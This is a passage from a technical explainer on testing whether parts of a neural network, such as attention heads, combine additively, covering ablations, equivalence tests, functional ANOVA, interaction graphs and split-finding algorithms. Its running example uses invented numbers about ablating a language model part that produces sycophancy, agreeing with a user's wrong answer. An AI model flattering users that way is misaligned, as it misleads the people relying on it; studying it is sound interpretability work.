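The exact relation between D and the additive error also requires X and Y to be independent. Observing the network on natural text does not guarantee this, so X and Y need to be drawn separately. For example, if the second group's activations always copied the first's, any function of both would be a function of the first alone. An additive model would then fit the observations perfectly, no matter how the network would behave if the two groups' activations differed.

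### Applying it to ablations

In an ablation experiment, each group has two settings, intact and removed. Suppose a researcher believes that part A of a model produces sycophancy and part B recalls facts. The output is the log-odds that the model will agree with a user's wrong answer rather than give the right one. The numbers here are invented, and the last two rows are alternative outcomes of the same double ablation.

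| Parts removed | Log-odds of agreeing | Probability of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 88% |
| A | −1.0 | 27% |
| B | 1.6 | 83% |
| A and B, first outcome | −1.4 | 20% |
| A and B, second outcome | −0.2 | 45% |

Removing A lowers the log-odds by 3.0 and removing B lowers them by 0.4. If the effects add, removing both should lower them by 3.4, to −1.4, as in the first outcome. In the second outcome, the four-point difference is 2.0 + 1.0 − 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.2. Here, removing B makes the model slightly less sycophantic when A is in place, but raises the log-odds of agreeing by 0.8 when A is gone. That could happen if the model still uses its facts to reject a wrong suggestion once it no longer defers.

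The first outcome is additive but not selective, because removing the supposed recall part still changes sycophancy. Additivity only requires that this change be the same whether or not A is present.

The second outcome also shows why the cross-split share should not be the only measure. Because of the interaction, the doubly ablated model agrees with the user 45% of the time, instead of the 20% expected without it. Yet the interaction's share is small enough that a researcher might call it negligible. If each part is equally likely to be intact or removed, the four log-odds have a variance of 1.54, of which the interaction accounts for 0.09, or about 6%. The share is small because part A has a large effect of its own.

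When the two settings are intact and removed, the sign of D is meaningful, and the average of D over prompts shows whether removing both parts generally has more or less effect than expected. (When X and X′ are two random draws, the average of D is always zero because swapping them reverses its sign, which is why the earlier calculation uses squares.) But the average can also be near zero when the interaction is +1.2 on half the prompts and −1.2 on the other half. Reporting the average of D² as well reveals such interactions.

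Researchers must also decide what "intact" means when one part feeds into another, because two legitimate choices can give opposite answers. Suppose B copies a signal from A, and the output equals B's activation. The output is 1 when nothing is removed and 0 when A, B or both are removed, so D = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the researcher instead holds B's activation at its original value while removing A, the output does not change and D is 0. The first experiment lets B change when A is removed, so it counts B's dependence on A as an interaction. The second tests only whether the later layers combine the two activations additively.

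### Tests of exact additivity

Computer scientists have studied how few evaluations are needed to detect that a function is not additive. A function of n variables is a direct sum if it equals f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), with each variable in its own group. *Direct Sum and Partitionability Testing over General Groups* (Bogdanov and Prakriya, 2021) gives a test that needs only four evaluations, whatever the number of variables. The test draws two random inputs, x and y, and randomly divides the variables into two sets. It then builds two hybrids, one that takes the first set of variables from x and the rest from y, and one that does the reverse. The function passes if f(x) + f(y) equals the sum of its values at the two hybrids, meaning that the four-point difference for that division is zero.

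A direct sum always passes. Conversely, a function that passes for every pair of inputs and every division must be a direct sum. With y fixed, splitting off the first variable writes f(x) as a function of x₁, plus f with x₁ replaced by y₁, minus the constant f(y). Repeating this for x₂, x₃ and so on leaves a sum of single-variable functions and constants.

Bogdanov and Prakriya's main result is that a function fails each round with probability at least a constant times its distance from the nearest direct sum, where distance is the fraction of inputs on which the two disagree. For x₁x₂ + x₃, that distance is one quarter. A random division separates x₁ from x₂ half the time, and D is then nonzero in a quarter of cases, so the function fails each round with probability 1/8. The probability that it passes 50 rounds is about 0.1%.

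A researcher can apply the test to a proposed split into several modules by treating each module as a single variable. But the test's definition of distance suits neural networks poorly, because it counts the inputs on which the network disagrees with an additive function and ignores the size of the disagreement. A network counts as far from additive if its modules interact by a millionth of a unit on every input, but as very close if they interact enormously on one input in a million. Rounding error alone will make nearly every network with real-valued outputs fail.

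Mentch and Hooker (2014), in *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests*, test whether two features contribute additively to a random forest's predictions. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and in their version each tree learns from a random subsample of the data. They choose N₁ values of the first feature and N₂ of the second, and record the forest's prediction for every combination in a table. From each prediction they subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the overall mean. If the effects are additive, the results should all be zero apart from noise.

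*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) illustrates this residual with a small table. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 20 in every row except the last, where it adds 60. In an additive version of the table, it would add 20 in the last row too.

| | Prediction, x₂ = 0 | Prediction, x₂ = 1 | Residual, x₂ = 0 | Residual, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
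| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 130 | −13.3 | 13.3 |

Only one cell differs from the additive version, but it shifts the means, so every residual is nonzero. The residuals contain the same information as the four-point differences. For the first and third rows, D = 100 − 120 − 70 + 130 = 40, and the corresponding residuals give 6.7 + 6.7 + 13.3 + 13.3 = 40.

Mentch and Hooker then test whether the residuals are larger than chance would produce. They estimate C, the covariance matrix of the residuals, from the variation among trees. The test statistic is rᵀC⁻¹r, where r is the vector of residuals and C⁻¹ is a generalised inverse, since the residuals in each row and column sum to zero. The statistic gives more weight to residuals that the forest estimates more precisely. If the effects are additive, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (N₁ − 1)(N₂ − 1) degrees of freedom.

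The method also works for groups of features. Ornithologists at Cornell wanted to know how pollution affects wood thrush populations. Mentch and Hooker tested whether three pollution measures (mercury deposition, acid deposition and soil pH) combine additively with elevation and abundance. They used four settings of each group, which gives 9 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 16.92 at the 5% level. The statistic was 52.30, so they rejected additivity. The test moved all the features in a group up together, from their 20th to their 80th percentiles, so it would have missed an interaction that appears only where mercury deposition is high and acid deposition is low. A test that moves a whole group of heads between a few settings has the same limitation.

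Larger grids cover more combinations, but they require more covariances, and Mentch and Hooker often found that power dropped markedly above about 30 grid points. To avoid this loss, they project the residuals onto a few random directions and average the p-values from many projections. In simulations with the product x₁x₂ and fairly noisy data, the ordinary test on 16 points detected the interaction in 8.5% of trials, and the projection test on 100 points still detected it in only 30.5%.

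### Where the randomness lies

Mentch and Hooker's p-value reflects how the forest's predictions would vary if the training data had been different. Their null hypothesis concerns the real relationship between pollution and birds, which the forest only estimates. The forest will almost certainly have nonzero residuals even if the real relationship is additive.

A trained neural network with fixed weights gives the same output every time it runs on the same input, apart from rounding, so the residuals have no sampling error and there is no matrix C to estimate. A single four-point difference clearly larger than rounding error refutes exact additivity, so a p-value for that hypothesis is unnecessary. The only randomness comes from the choice of prompts and replacement values, and it affects the estimate of how large the interaction is on average.

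Researchers who want to know about the training process need more than one model. *iLOCO* (2025) describes a method that trains four: one with all the features, two that each leave out one of the two features being tested, and one that leaves out both. It derives a confidence interval for the interaction from the models' errors on test data. Gao and Sun need only two models, trained on separate data. They measure an interaction in the first model, then check how much of it the second reproduces. In data on French motor insurance, the strongest interaction in the first model was between a vehicle's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The second model reproduced only 3% of the fifth strongest, between age and region, so that interaction was almost entirely an accident of the training data.

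An insurer looking for real patterns in claims can reasonably discard the second interaction. A developer about to ablate part of a particular language model has more reason to consider it, because an interaction that arose by accident in training still affects what that model does.

### Stating a tolerance

Exact additivity is nearly always false, so in practice a test should check whether the interaction is smaller than a stated tolerance. Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, traces the problem with testing exact hypotheses to Joseph Berkson's 1938 warning that a large enough sample will make even trivial departures detectable. In 1954 Hodges and Lehmann proposed testing whether an effect is large enough to matter, and in 1987 Schuirmann introduced the two one-sided tests procedure, now the usual form of equivalence test.

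For an interaction with mean D̄ and a tolerance of Δ, one test tries to reject the hypothesis that D̄ is Δ or more, and the other tries to reject the hypothesis that it is −Δ or less. The researcher may call the interaction negligible only if both tests reject. *Multiple testing* (2026) points out that using two tests here requires no correction. If the true interaction is outside the tolerance, a false claim of equivalence requires wrongly rejecting one particular hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time when each test is at the 5% level. Since each test allows 5% on its own side, the researcher should compare the 90% confidence interval with the tolerance.

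For example, *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI*, a survey of university students in Peru, reports two interactions that did not differ significantly from zero. Both were tested for equivalence to zero with a tolerance of 0.10. The first passed, with a 90% interval from −0.063 to 0.023. The second narrowly failed, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.102. An ordinary significance test would have detected no interaction in either case, but only the first result shows that any interaction is small.

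According to Hait, an interval wholly inside the tolerance establishes that the effect is negligible, one wholly outside establishes that it is meaningful, and any other interval leaves the question open. With a tolerance of 0.2 for the sycophancy experiment, an interval from −0.05 to 0.15 would support additivity, one from 0.9 to 1.5 would refute it, and one from −0.1 to 0.5 would do neither. An interval from 0.03 to 0.12 would show an interaction that is significantly different from zero but negligible.

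If the four-point differences have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, a 90% interval from 50 prompts extends 0.23 on either side of the estimate. That is too wide to establish additivity within a tolerance of 0.2, even if the estimate is exactly zero. With 400 prompts the interval extends only 0.08 on either side, and any estimate between about −0.12 and 0.12 would pass. Hait also proves that if the tolerance shrinks faster than the sampling error as data accumulate, no statistical procedure can reliably tell negligible effects from meaningful ones.

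For the cross-split share, which cannot be negative, one test is enough. The researcher needs a 95% upper confidence limit below the tolerance.

Gao and Sun's method shows how much then depends on the tolerance. They test the opposite claim, that an interaction is large enough to keep, and require the strength reproduced by the second model to exceed three floors: a quarter of the interaction's strength in the first model, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs of features, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. They added the last two because they proved that a rule based only on the percentage reproduced can keep arbitrarily weak interactions. In the insurance data, the interaction between age and brand had a reproduced strength of 0.118, with a standard error of 0.0002, against a floor of 0.038. With about 179,000 evaluation rows, the sampling error hardly mattered,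 and the choice of floor decided which interactions passed.

The same will be true of a language model that a researcher can run on as many prompts as the budget allows. Researchers therefore need to justify the tolerance by the effect an interaction of that size would have. Gao and Sun's floor of 2% of the standard deviation corresponds to a cross-split share of 0.02², or 0.04%. In the sycophancy example the share was 6%, about 150 times as large, and the interaction more than doubled the rate of agreement after a double ablation. A developer who plans to remove both parts might start from the largest acceptable error in predicting that rate and convert it to log-odds.

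### Adapting a significance test for a fixed model

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) tests individual features in a way that allows valid inference about one trained model. It keeps the model fixed and treats only the test examples as random. For each example, it replaces one feature with a neutral value, such as its mean in the training data, and records how much the model's error increases. If the feature is useful, the error should increase on more than half the examples.

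The test counts the increases. Under the borderline null hypothesis, that the median change is zero, the count is distributed like the number of heads in tosses of a fair coin. With 100 examples, the test at the 5% level rejects if the error increases on 59 or more. If it increases on exactly 58, the test rejects at random about a quarter of the time, which makes the false positive rate exactly 5%. The test needs no large-sample approximation and no retraining.

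Giesecke and colleagues tried this on neural networks that had learned a function of 12 features, with 7 irrelevant features mixed in. In all ten repetitions, the test identified the 12 relevant features and none of the irrelevant ones. This result depended on leaving the other features at their true values while testing each one. When they instead set every feature to its neutral value and restored one at a time, the test never detected x₄ and x₅, which affected the output only through the term 2x₄x₅. Both had a mean of zero, so restoring one while the other was at its neutral value did not change the output.

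Giesecke and colleagues note that the method extends to sets of features. It would show whether a set of heads matters to the model's accuracy, but it would need several changes to test whether two sets interact.

The first is to replace the change in error with a four-point difference, computed from runs with neither set removed, each removed alone, and both removed. The difference should use the model's output rather than its error, because the two removals can interact in their effect on error even when their effects on the output are additive. Suppose the right answer and the model's output are both 0, removing either set adds 1 to the output, and removing both adds 2. The effects on the output are additive, but the squared errors are 0, 1, 1 and 4, and their four-point difference is 2.

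As in any equivalence test, the null hypothesis also has to change, in this case to an interaction larger than the tolerance. The researcher could count the prompts on which the absolute value of D is below the tolerance, and reject the null hypothesis if they make up significantly more than half of the total.

Requiring the interaction to be within the tolerance on only half of prompts is far too lenient for most safety claims. For x₁x₂ + x₃ under the split {1} | {2,3}, D is zero in three quarters of cases, so a test of the median would pass a split in which the interaction accounts for half the variance. The same counting method can support the stricter claim that the interaction is within the tolerance on at least 95% of prompts, if the fair coin is replaced by one that comes up heads 95% of the time. Such a coin gives 59 heads in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so 59 independent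 prompts, all within the tolerance, would be just enough to support the claim at the 5% level.

These prompts must be independent of one another, so ten paraphrases of the same question can't count as ten examples. Giesecke and colleagues faced this problem with mortgage records, in which each loan appears once for every month of its life. They averaged the error over each loan's months and counted the loan as one example. A researcher studying sycophancy could likewise average the absolute value of D over the paraphrases of each question, then compare that average with the tolerance.

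## Finding a split when none is given

All of these tests require the researcher to name the groups in advance, which is often impossible. Suppose 20 attention heads seem to matter when a model answers a mistaken user, but it is unclear which ones recall the fact and which ones make the model defer to the user. Testing all 524,287 ways to split the heads into two groups would take far too long, but knowing which of the 190 pairs of heads interact is enough to find any exact split.

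### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) writes a function of d variables as a constant, plus an effect of each variable alone, plus an effect of each pair, and so on up to a term that contains every variable:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, …, x_d).

In a network, the variables can be any parts that the researcher can set separately, such as the outputs of the 20 heads.

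The formula alone does not determine the terms, since moving 5x₁ from f₁ into f₁₂ leaves the sum unchanged. The terms are unique if the variables are independent and every term averages to zero over each of its own variables, whatever the values of the others. Muehlenstaedt, Roustant and colleagues (2010) show how to calculate them in *Data-driven Kriging models based on FANOVA-decomposition*. The constant f₀ is the mean of f. The effect f₁(x₁) is the average of f for a given x₁, minus f₀. The pair effect f₁₂(x₁, x₂) is the average of f for given values of both, minus f₀, f₁ and f₂. Terms for larger sets of variables follow the same pattern.

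For example, let two units each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the output be x₁x₂. The mean is 1/4. For a given x₁ the average output is x₁/2, so f₁ = x₁/2 − 1/4, and f₂ has the same form. The remainder, (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), is the pair effect.

The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Here each of the three terms has a variance of 1/16, and the output has a variance of 3/16. Two thirds of the variance therefore comes from single-variable effects, even though the formula is a product. If the units were −1 or +1 instead, the single-variable effects would be zero and all the variance would come from the interaction. The size of an interaction depends on how the variables are distributed. Muehlenstaedt and colleagues point out that, for a continuous function, whether the interaction exists does not depend on the distribution, as long as the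 distribution covers the whole range of inputs.

A term's Sobol index is its variance divided by the variance of the output. A split's cross-split share is the sum of the Sobol indices of all terms with variables on both sides of the split.

### Measures of interaction

With 20 heads there are 1,048,575 Sobol indices, too many to estimate one by one. A variable's total index, a common summary, adds up the Sobol indices of every term containing that variable. If the total index exceeds the variable's own single-variable index, the variable interacts with at least one other, but the total index does not identify which. Muehlenstaedt and colleagues compare two functions of six variables. One is a cosine of a weighted sum of x₁, x₂ and x₃ plus a sine of a weighted sum of x₄, x₅ and x₆, so it splits exactly in two. The other has an extra term in x₃ and x₄ that makes the two groups interact. Plots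 of the single-variable and total indices differ between the two functions but do not show that only one of them splits.

Friedman's H-statistic measures a particular pair. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, start from the partial dependence Fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ), which is the model's average output when two variables take given values and the others vary as they do in the data. After subtracting the means, they compute

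H²ⱼₖ = Σ(Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ)² / ΣFⱼₖ²,

where the sums run over the data points. If the variables are independent, H² is the variance of the pair effect as a fraction of the variance of the pair effect and the two single-variable effects together.

The denominator of H² can make a weak interaction score higher than a strong one. A pair effect with a variance of 1 gets an H² of only 0.1 if the two variables' own effects have a combined variance of 9, whereas a pair effect with a variance of 0.1 gets an H² of 1 if the variables have no effects of their own. *REPID* (2022) therefore warns that the pair with the highest H² may not have the strongest interaction. When neither variable matters, H² is a ratio of two tiny numbers and can take almost any value. In a simulation in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021), H² detected the real interaction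 but also indicated strong interactions among pure-noise variables. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a worse case, where the two highest-ranked pairs were irrelevant and H² missed the real interaction. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole output when only influential interactions are of interest, which avoids most of these false alarms.

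*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) also notes that there is no agreed value at which H counts as high, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that H can exceed 1. To judge significance, Friedman and Popescu fit a model without interactions, shuffle its errors to create artificial data, retrain the full model on those data and recompute H. In a test with 100 variables, eight of which mattered, ten rounds were enough to distinguish the five interacting variables from the three with purely additive effects. Nobody could retrain a large language model this way for every test. Like Mentch and Hooker's test, the procedure tests for interactions in the data rather than in one trained model.

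A more basic weakness is that partial dependence averages over all the other variables. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let the output be x₁x₂x₃. For any fixed x₁ and x₂, the average over x₃ is zero. Every single-variable and pair effect is therefore zero, and all the variance comes from the three-variable term, so the pairwise H-statistic is 0/0, which is undefined.

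The total interaction index avoids this by adding the variances of all terms that contain both variables, including terms with three or more variables. The table compares x₁x₂x₃ with a function made up only of pairwise terms, and gives the index as a share of the output's variance.

| Measure | x₁x₂x₃ | x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol index of x₁ alone | 0 | 0 |
| Total index of x₁ | 1 | 2/3 |
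| Sobol index of the pair {1,2} | 0 | 1/3 |
| H² of the pair {1,2} | 0/0 | 1 |
| Total interaction index of {1,2} | 1 | 1/3 |
| H² of the triple {1,2,3} | 1 | 0 |

The total interaction index is positive for every pair in both functions, so it can't be used to tell whether variables interact in pairs or all together. Friedman and Popescu's three-variable version of H can. The form of the interaction can't be determined from the index either. In *Interactions and computer experiments*, Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti give the example of a function equal to x₁ + x₂ + x₃, plus x₁x₂ when x₄ is above one half. All three pairs among x₁, x₂ and x₄ have a positive index, but you can't tell from these values that x₄ is a switch. Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that no single method identifies every kind of interaction. This matters less for finding a split, because any kind of interaction between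 two variables is a reason to keep them together.

### The interaction graph

An interaction graph has a point for each variable and a line between each pair that interacts.

1. Draw a random setting of every variable, and a second random setting of variables i and j.
2. Run the network with all four combinations of the two settings of i and j, leaving the other variables alone, and compute the four-point difference.
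3. Repeat with new draws, average the squared differences and divide by 4. This estimates the total interaction index. Divide by the variance of the output to get a share.
4. Do the same for every pair, and draw a line wherever the share exceeds a threshold.
5. Read off the groups.

The estimator in step 3 comes from Liu and Owen. Fruth, Roustant and Kuhnt, in *Total Interaction Index*, show that it is unbiased, never negative and exactly zero for a pair that does not interact. Other estimators subtract one large estimate from another, so sampling error can make an absent interaction look present. Twenty heads form 190 pairs, so 400 sets of four runs per pair would require 304,000 runs.

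For f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₄, where each variable is again −1 or +1, the variance is 3. The pairs {1,2} and {2,3} each have a share of one third, and the other four pairs have zero. The graph is a chain from 1 to 2 to 3, with 4 on its own.

One of two ways to read groups from this graph is to find its cliques. A clique is a set of points that all have lines to one another, with no other point that could be added. The cliques here are {1,2}, {2,3} and {4}. Muehlenstaedt and colleagues show that a function can always be written as a sum of functions, one for each clique. However, the blocks {1,2} and {2,3} overlap. Changing x₂ changes both x₁x₂ and x₂x₃, so an engineer could not remove one block and leave the other intact.

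A connected component is a set of points that one can travel between along the lines. The components here are {1,2,3} and {4}. They are the independent modules because no term of the function contains variables from both. Any finer split separates variables that share a term. Separating x₁ from x₂ and x₃ loses a third of the variance, and separating x₂ from the other two loses two thirds. The cliques still show that the effects of x₁ and x₃ add as long as x₂ stays fixed.

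The two readings are easy to confuse because the software reports cliques. The package described in R Documentation's *FANOVA graph estimation* returns the index for each pair, with a 95% confidence interval, and a list of cliques. It was designed to help predict the output of slow computer simulations, where overlapping blocks are fine. A researcher looking for modules has to work out the connected components separately.

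### How the threshold changes the answer

Estimated interactions in a real network are rarely zero, so the groups depend on the threshold. Suppose the chain has one weak link, as in f = x₁x₂ + 0.3x₂x₃ + x₄. The variance is 2.09, and the pair {2,3} accounts for 0.09 of it, or 4.3%. At a threshold of 1%, the modules are {1,2,3} and {4}. At 10%, they are {1,2}, {3} and {4}. Muehlenstaedt and colleagues suggest 1% as an example of a suitably small threshold, but they use 10% in one of their demonstrations.

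Fruth and colleagues applied a threshold to the interactions in a simulation of sheet metal forming with five inputs. Removing the weak interactions left one group of three inputs and two inputs on their own, and a prediction model built on those groups had a 30% smaller error than the standard model. That is a good reason to ignore the weak interactions when predicting sheet metal thickness, but it would not show that they are harmless in a safety application, where a rare interaction may matter more than the average error.

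Another danger is that weak interactions add up. Suppose there are two groups of ten heads, and each of the 100 pairs that cross between them has an interaction worth 0.9% of the variance. Each interaction falls below a 1% threshold, so the graph shows two separate modules, but together the interactions make up 90% of the variance. After reading a split from the graph, a researcher should therefore measure its total cross-split share on prompts not used in the search.

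### Searching for the best split

Bogdanov and Wang replace the threshold with a target number of groups, k. Their simpler algorithm scores the interaction of every pair of variables, then deletes lines from the graph, weakest first, until the graph splits into k components. They prove that the resulting split's error is at most (8k − 10)n²(4δ + ε), where n is the number of variables, δ is the error of the best possible split and ε is the error in the pair scores. With 20 heads, two groups and perfect scores, the bound is 9,600 times the best possible error, so the guarantee is useful mainly when a nearly exact split exists.

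Their other algorithm works with whole splits. The squared error of a split is the total variance of the functional ANOVA terms that it cuts. This error is submodular: moving a variable to one side of the split adds no more to the error when that side already contains more variables. An algorithm by Maurice Queyranne can therefore find the two-group split with the smallest error after evaluating on the order of n³ splits, instead of all 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. Bogdanov and Wang extend the proof to errors estimated from samples. With high probability, the squared error of the split they find is within any chosen ε of the minimum, and the running time grows roughly as n⁵/ε².

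This result depends on squared error. If error is instead the fraction of inputs on which the function and its approximation disagree, finding a split within a small margin of the best is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. This holds even with three variables, provided each can take many values. Under squared error, the problem is also hard when the number of groups, k, is large. For a fixed k, Bogdanov and Wang can come within a factor of 2 − 2/k of the smallest squared error, plus ε, but the time grows as nᵏ. If k is unlimited, a standard conjecture in complexity theory rules out good approximations.

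The split that removes the least interaction variance may not be the interesting one. Suppose ten variables form two groups of five, with an interaction of variance 1 between every pair inside a group and 0.1 between every pair across the groups. An eleventh variable interacts only with one member of the first group, with variance 0.5. Separating the two groups removes a total variance of 25 × 0.1 = 2.5, whereas cutting off the eleventh variable removes 0.5. The optimal algorithm would therefore cut off the eleventh variable, while the simpler one, which deletes the weakest lines first, would find the two groups. Similarly, an attention head that does nothing can always form a perfect module of its own.

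One solution is to fix a member of each group in advance. Bogdanov and Wang find the best-scoring split that keeps two chosen variables apart, as a step in their method for three or more groups. A researcher who already knows one head that recalls facts and one that produces deference could use the same step to assign the other 18. In the example with eleven variables, choosing one variable from each group of five makes the natural split score best.

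Bogdanov and Wang tested both algorithms on random quadratic functions and counted how often each found the best split. With 5 variables, the submodular algorithm succeeded 9,896 times and the pairwise one 7,709 times. With 100 variables, the counts were 6,802 and 918. The pairwise algorithm's mistakes were usually modest. Its average error at 100 variables was 1.28 times the optimum, compared with 1.03 for the submodular algorithm and 73 for putting every variable in its own group.

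They then used the algorithms in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to control simulated bodies such as an ant, a cheetah or a human. They split the advantage, a function that measures how much better an action is than the program's average action. If the advantage is a sum over groups of joints, the program can learn about each group separately, with less noise. The submodular algorithm scored highest on most of the eight tasks, each run ten times. The better scores show that the splits helped the program learn, but an approximate split can help by reducing noise even if the joints interact.

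### Testing whether any split exists

Before searching for a split, one might test whether one exists. Such a test must accept every function that splits exactly into k groups of variables, and usually reject any function that differs from all of these on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Bogdanov and Wang's test needs on the order of kn³/ε evaluations of a function of n variables, with all inputs chosen in advance. Bogdanov and Prakriya reduced this to kn²(log n)²/ε, and to (n − k)(log n + 1/ε) + 1/ε if the choice of each input can depend on earlier results. For 100 variables, two groups and ε = 0.1, these formulas give about 20 million, 4 million and 1,400 evaluations, ignoring constant factors.

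The adaptive test needs far fewer evaluations because it looks for one pair of variables that must belong together, merges them into a single variable and starts again with a smaller problem. No test can do much better, because a function can have random outputs except that it ignores one hidden variable. Such a function splits, since the ignored variable can stand alone, but its outputs look completely random until two evaluations differ only in that variable. The number of evaluations needed to find the variable is roughly proportional to n. Like other tests of exact additivity, these tests will reject almost any real network.

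### Correlated inputs

When the variables are correlated, the usual functional ANOVA calculation can find an interaction in a purely additive function. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or +1, with a correlation of 0.5, and let f = x₁ + x₂. For a given x₁, the average of x₂ is 0.5x₁, so the calculation gives f₁ = 1.5x₁ and, likewise, f₂ = 1.5x₂. The pair effect then has to be −0.5(x₁ + x₂) for the terms to sum to f.

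In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed a generalised version that built on earlier work by Charles Stone. It requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own variables, so a pair effect cannot contain anything that a function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone could capture. In the example, this gives the expected answer of f₁ = x₁, f₂ = x₂ and no interaction. But because the two terms are correlated, their variances no longer add up to the variance of the output, which is 3 even though each term has a variance of 1. Sobol indices therefore can no longer be read simply as shares of the variance.

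Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give the first explicit description of the functions that can appear in each term when the inputs are continuous. For each set of variables, they multiply one Legendre polynomial per variable (a standard family of polynomials that integrate to zero) and divide by the joint probability density of those variables. The result, multiplied by any function of only some of those variables, averages to zero, as Hooker's condition requires, because the density cancels and the integral over a missing variable is zero. They prove that every function with finite variance has a unique and stable expansion in these building blocks. One can then estimate the decomposition by fitting the coefficients with least squares, although they leave how fast the estimates converge to later work.

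The theorem requires the density to stay above some positive constant, so that every combination of values within the range can occur. Activations inside a network will often violate this requirement, for instance when one head copies another. Drawing each part's activations from a different prompt restores the classical decomposition but brings back the problem of combinations that never occur in use.

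Correlations can also affect what a model learns. Friedman and Popescu explain that if two inputs are highly correlated in the training data, a model can represent an additive relationship through an interaction between them and still predict accurately. They call such an interaction spurious because it does not exist in the real relationship, but it still affects what the trained model does.

### Splits that appear only after a rotation

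The interaction graph can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong coordinates. For example, the function x₁x₂ does not split between x₁ and x₂, but it equals p²/2 − q²/2, which splits exactly between p = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and q = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

Second derivatives can reveal such a rotation. Two variables of a smooth function do not interact if their mixed derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is zero everywhere. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives at a point, so a function splits into groups when its Hessian has the same block structure at every point, with zeros outside the blocks. In *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*, Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024) search for a rotation that produces this structure.

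The method first computes the gradient at many points and discards directions along which the output never changes. Next it computes the Hessians H₁, …, H_N at those points and looks for matrices A that nearly commute with all of them, meaning that AHₙ − HₙA is close to zero for every n. It takes a random combination of these matrices, makes it symmetric, and uses its eigenvectors as the new axes. In those axes, all the Hessians are approximately block diagonal at once, and each block is a module. Finally, it rotates the axes inside each block to remove as many remaining interactions as possible.

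A single Hessian can't show that a network's computation splits, because every symmetric matrix is diagonal in some set of perpendicular axes. Any purely quadratic function therefore splits completely after a suitable rotation. Evidence for a split comes from finding one rotation that block-diagonalizes many different Hessians. Ba and colleagues prove that the finest block structure is unique, apart from the order of the blocks and rotations within them. The directions can still be ambiguous if two blocks are identical. For example, x₁² + x₂² splits along any pair of perpendicular axes.

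They tested the method on 50 functions of 10 to 15 variables, each built from small groups of variables and then randomly rotated. It recovered the correct block sizes every time, including when they slightly perturbed the functions. The step that looks for the simplest form within each block was less reliable. In separate tests on matrices of size five, reported in the journal version of the paper, it succeeded in 71 of 100 cases from random starting points and in 93 with a more systematic search. A researcher who only wants to identify the modules can skip this step.

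One obstacle to using the method on large networks is that many networks use a nonlinearity that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) has a mixed derivative of zero everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, so Hessians at random points would make the effects of x₁ and x₂ look additive. They aren't, because the output is 2 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when either or both are −1, which gives a four-point difference of 2. Borgonovo and colleagues identify this kind of piecewise definition as a source of interactions in its own right. Smooth nonlinearities avoid the problem in principle, as long as the sampled points include the regions where the function bends.

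The other obstacle is size, because finding the commuting matrices for d variables involves a matrix with d² rows and d² columns. For a layer with a thousand neurons, that matrix has a trillion entries, so a researcher would first have to narrow the search to a few dozen directions.

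## Detecting interactions in neural networks and language models

Measuring every pair of parts separately soon takes a lot of computation. Three layers of a mid-sized language model contain 96 attention heads, which form 4,560 pairs. At 400 sets of four runs per pair, an interaction graph would take 7.3 million runs. Researchers have looked for shortcuts that use the network's weights, its derivatives, or a careful choice of which parts to remove together. They developed most of these methods for inputs such as words. The same mathematics applies to attention heads, but separation between inputs does not prove separation inside the network.

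### Weights, derivatives and masks

Michael Tsang and colleagues introduced an early shortcut, Neural Interaction Detection, in 2018. It requires no runs of the network. Two inputs can interact only if their signals meet somewhere, so the method looks for units in the first layer that give weight to both:

score(i, j) = Σᵤ zᵤ · min(|wᵤᵢ|, |wᵤⱼ|).

Here wᵤᵢ is the weight from input i to first-layer unit u. To get zᵤ, one multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adds up the results.

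A score of zero does not rule out an interaction, because the inputs may combine in a later layer. For example, if two first-layer units compute a = max(0, x₁) and b = max(0, x₂), and a second-layer unit computes max(0, a + b − 1), the score is zero. Yet the inputs interact: when each is either 0 or 1, the output is 1 only if both are 1. A positive score does not prove an interaction either. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂) has a score of 2, but it equals x₁ + x₂. The method suits small networks with plain layers and is now mainly of historical interest. In a transformer, attention multiplies activations by one another, so it is even harder to tell from the weights alone which effects add.

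Integrated Hessians, which Joseph Janizek and colleagues published in 2021, uses the mixed second derivative. It averages this derivative along the straight line from a baseline b, such as an input of all zeros, to the actual input x:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · Fᵢⱼ(b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ,

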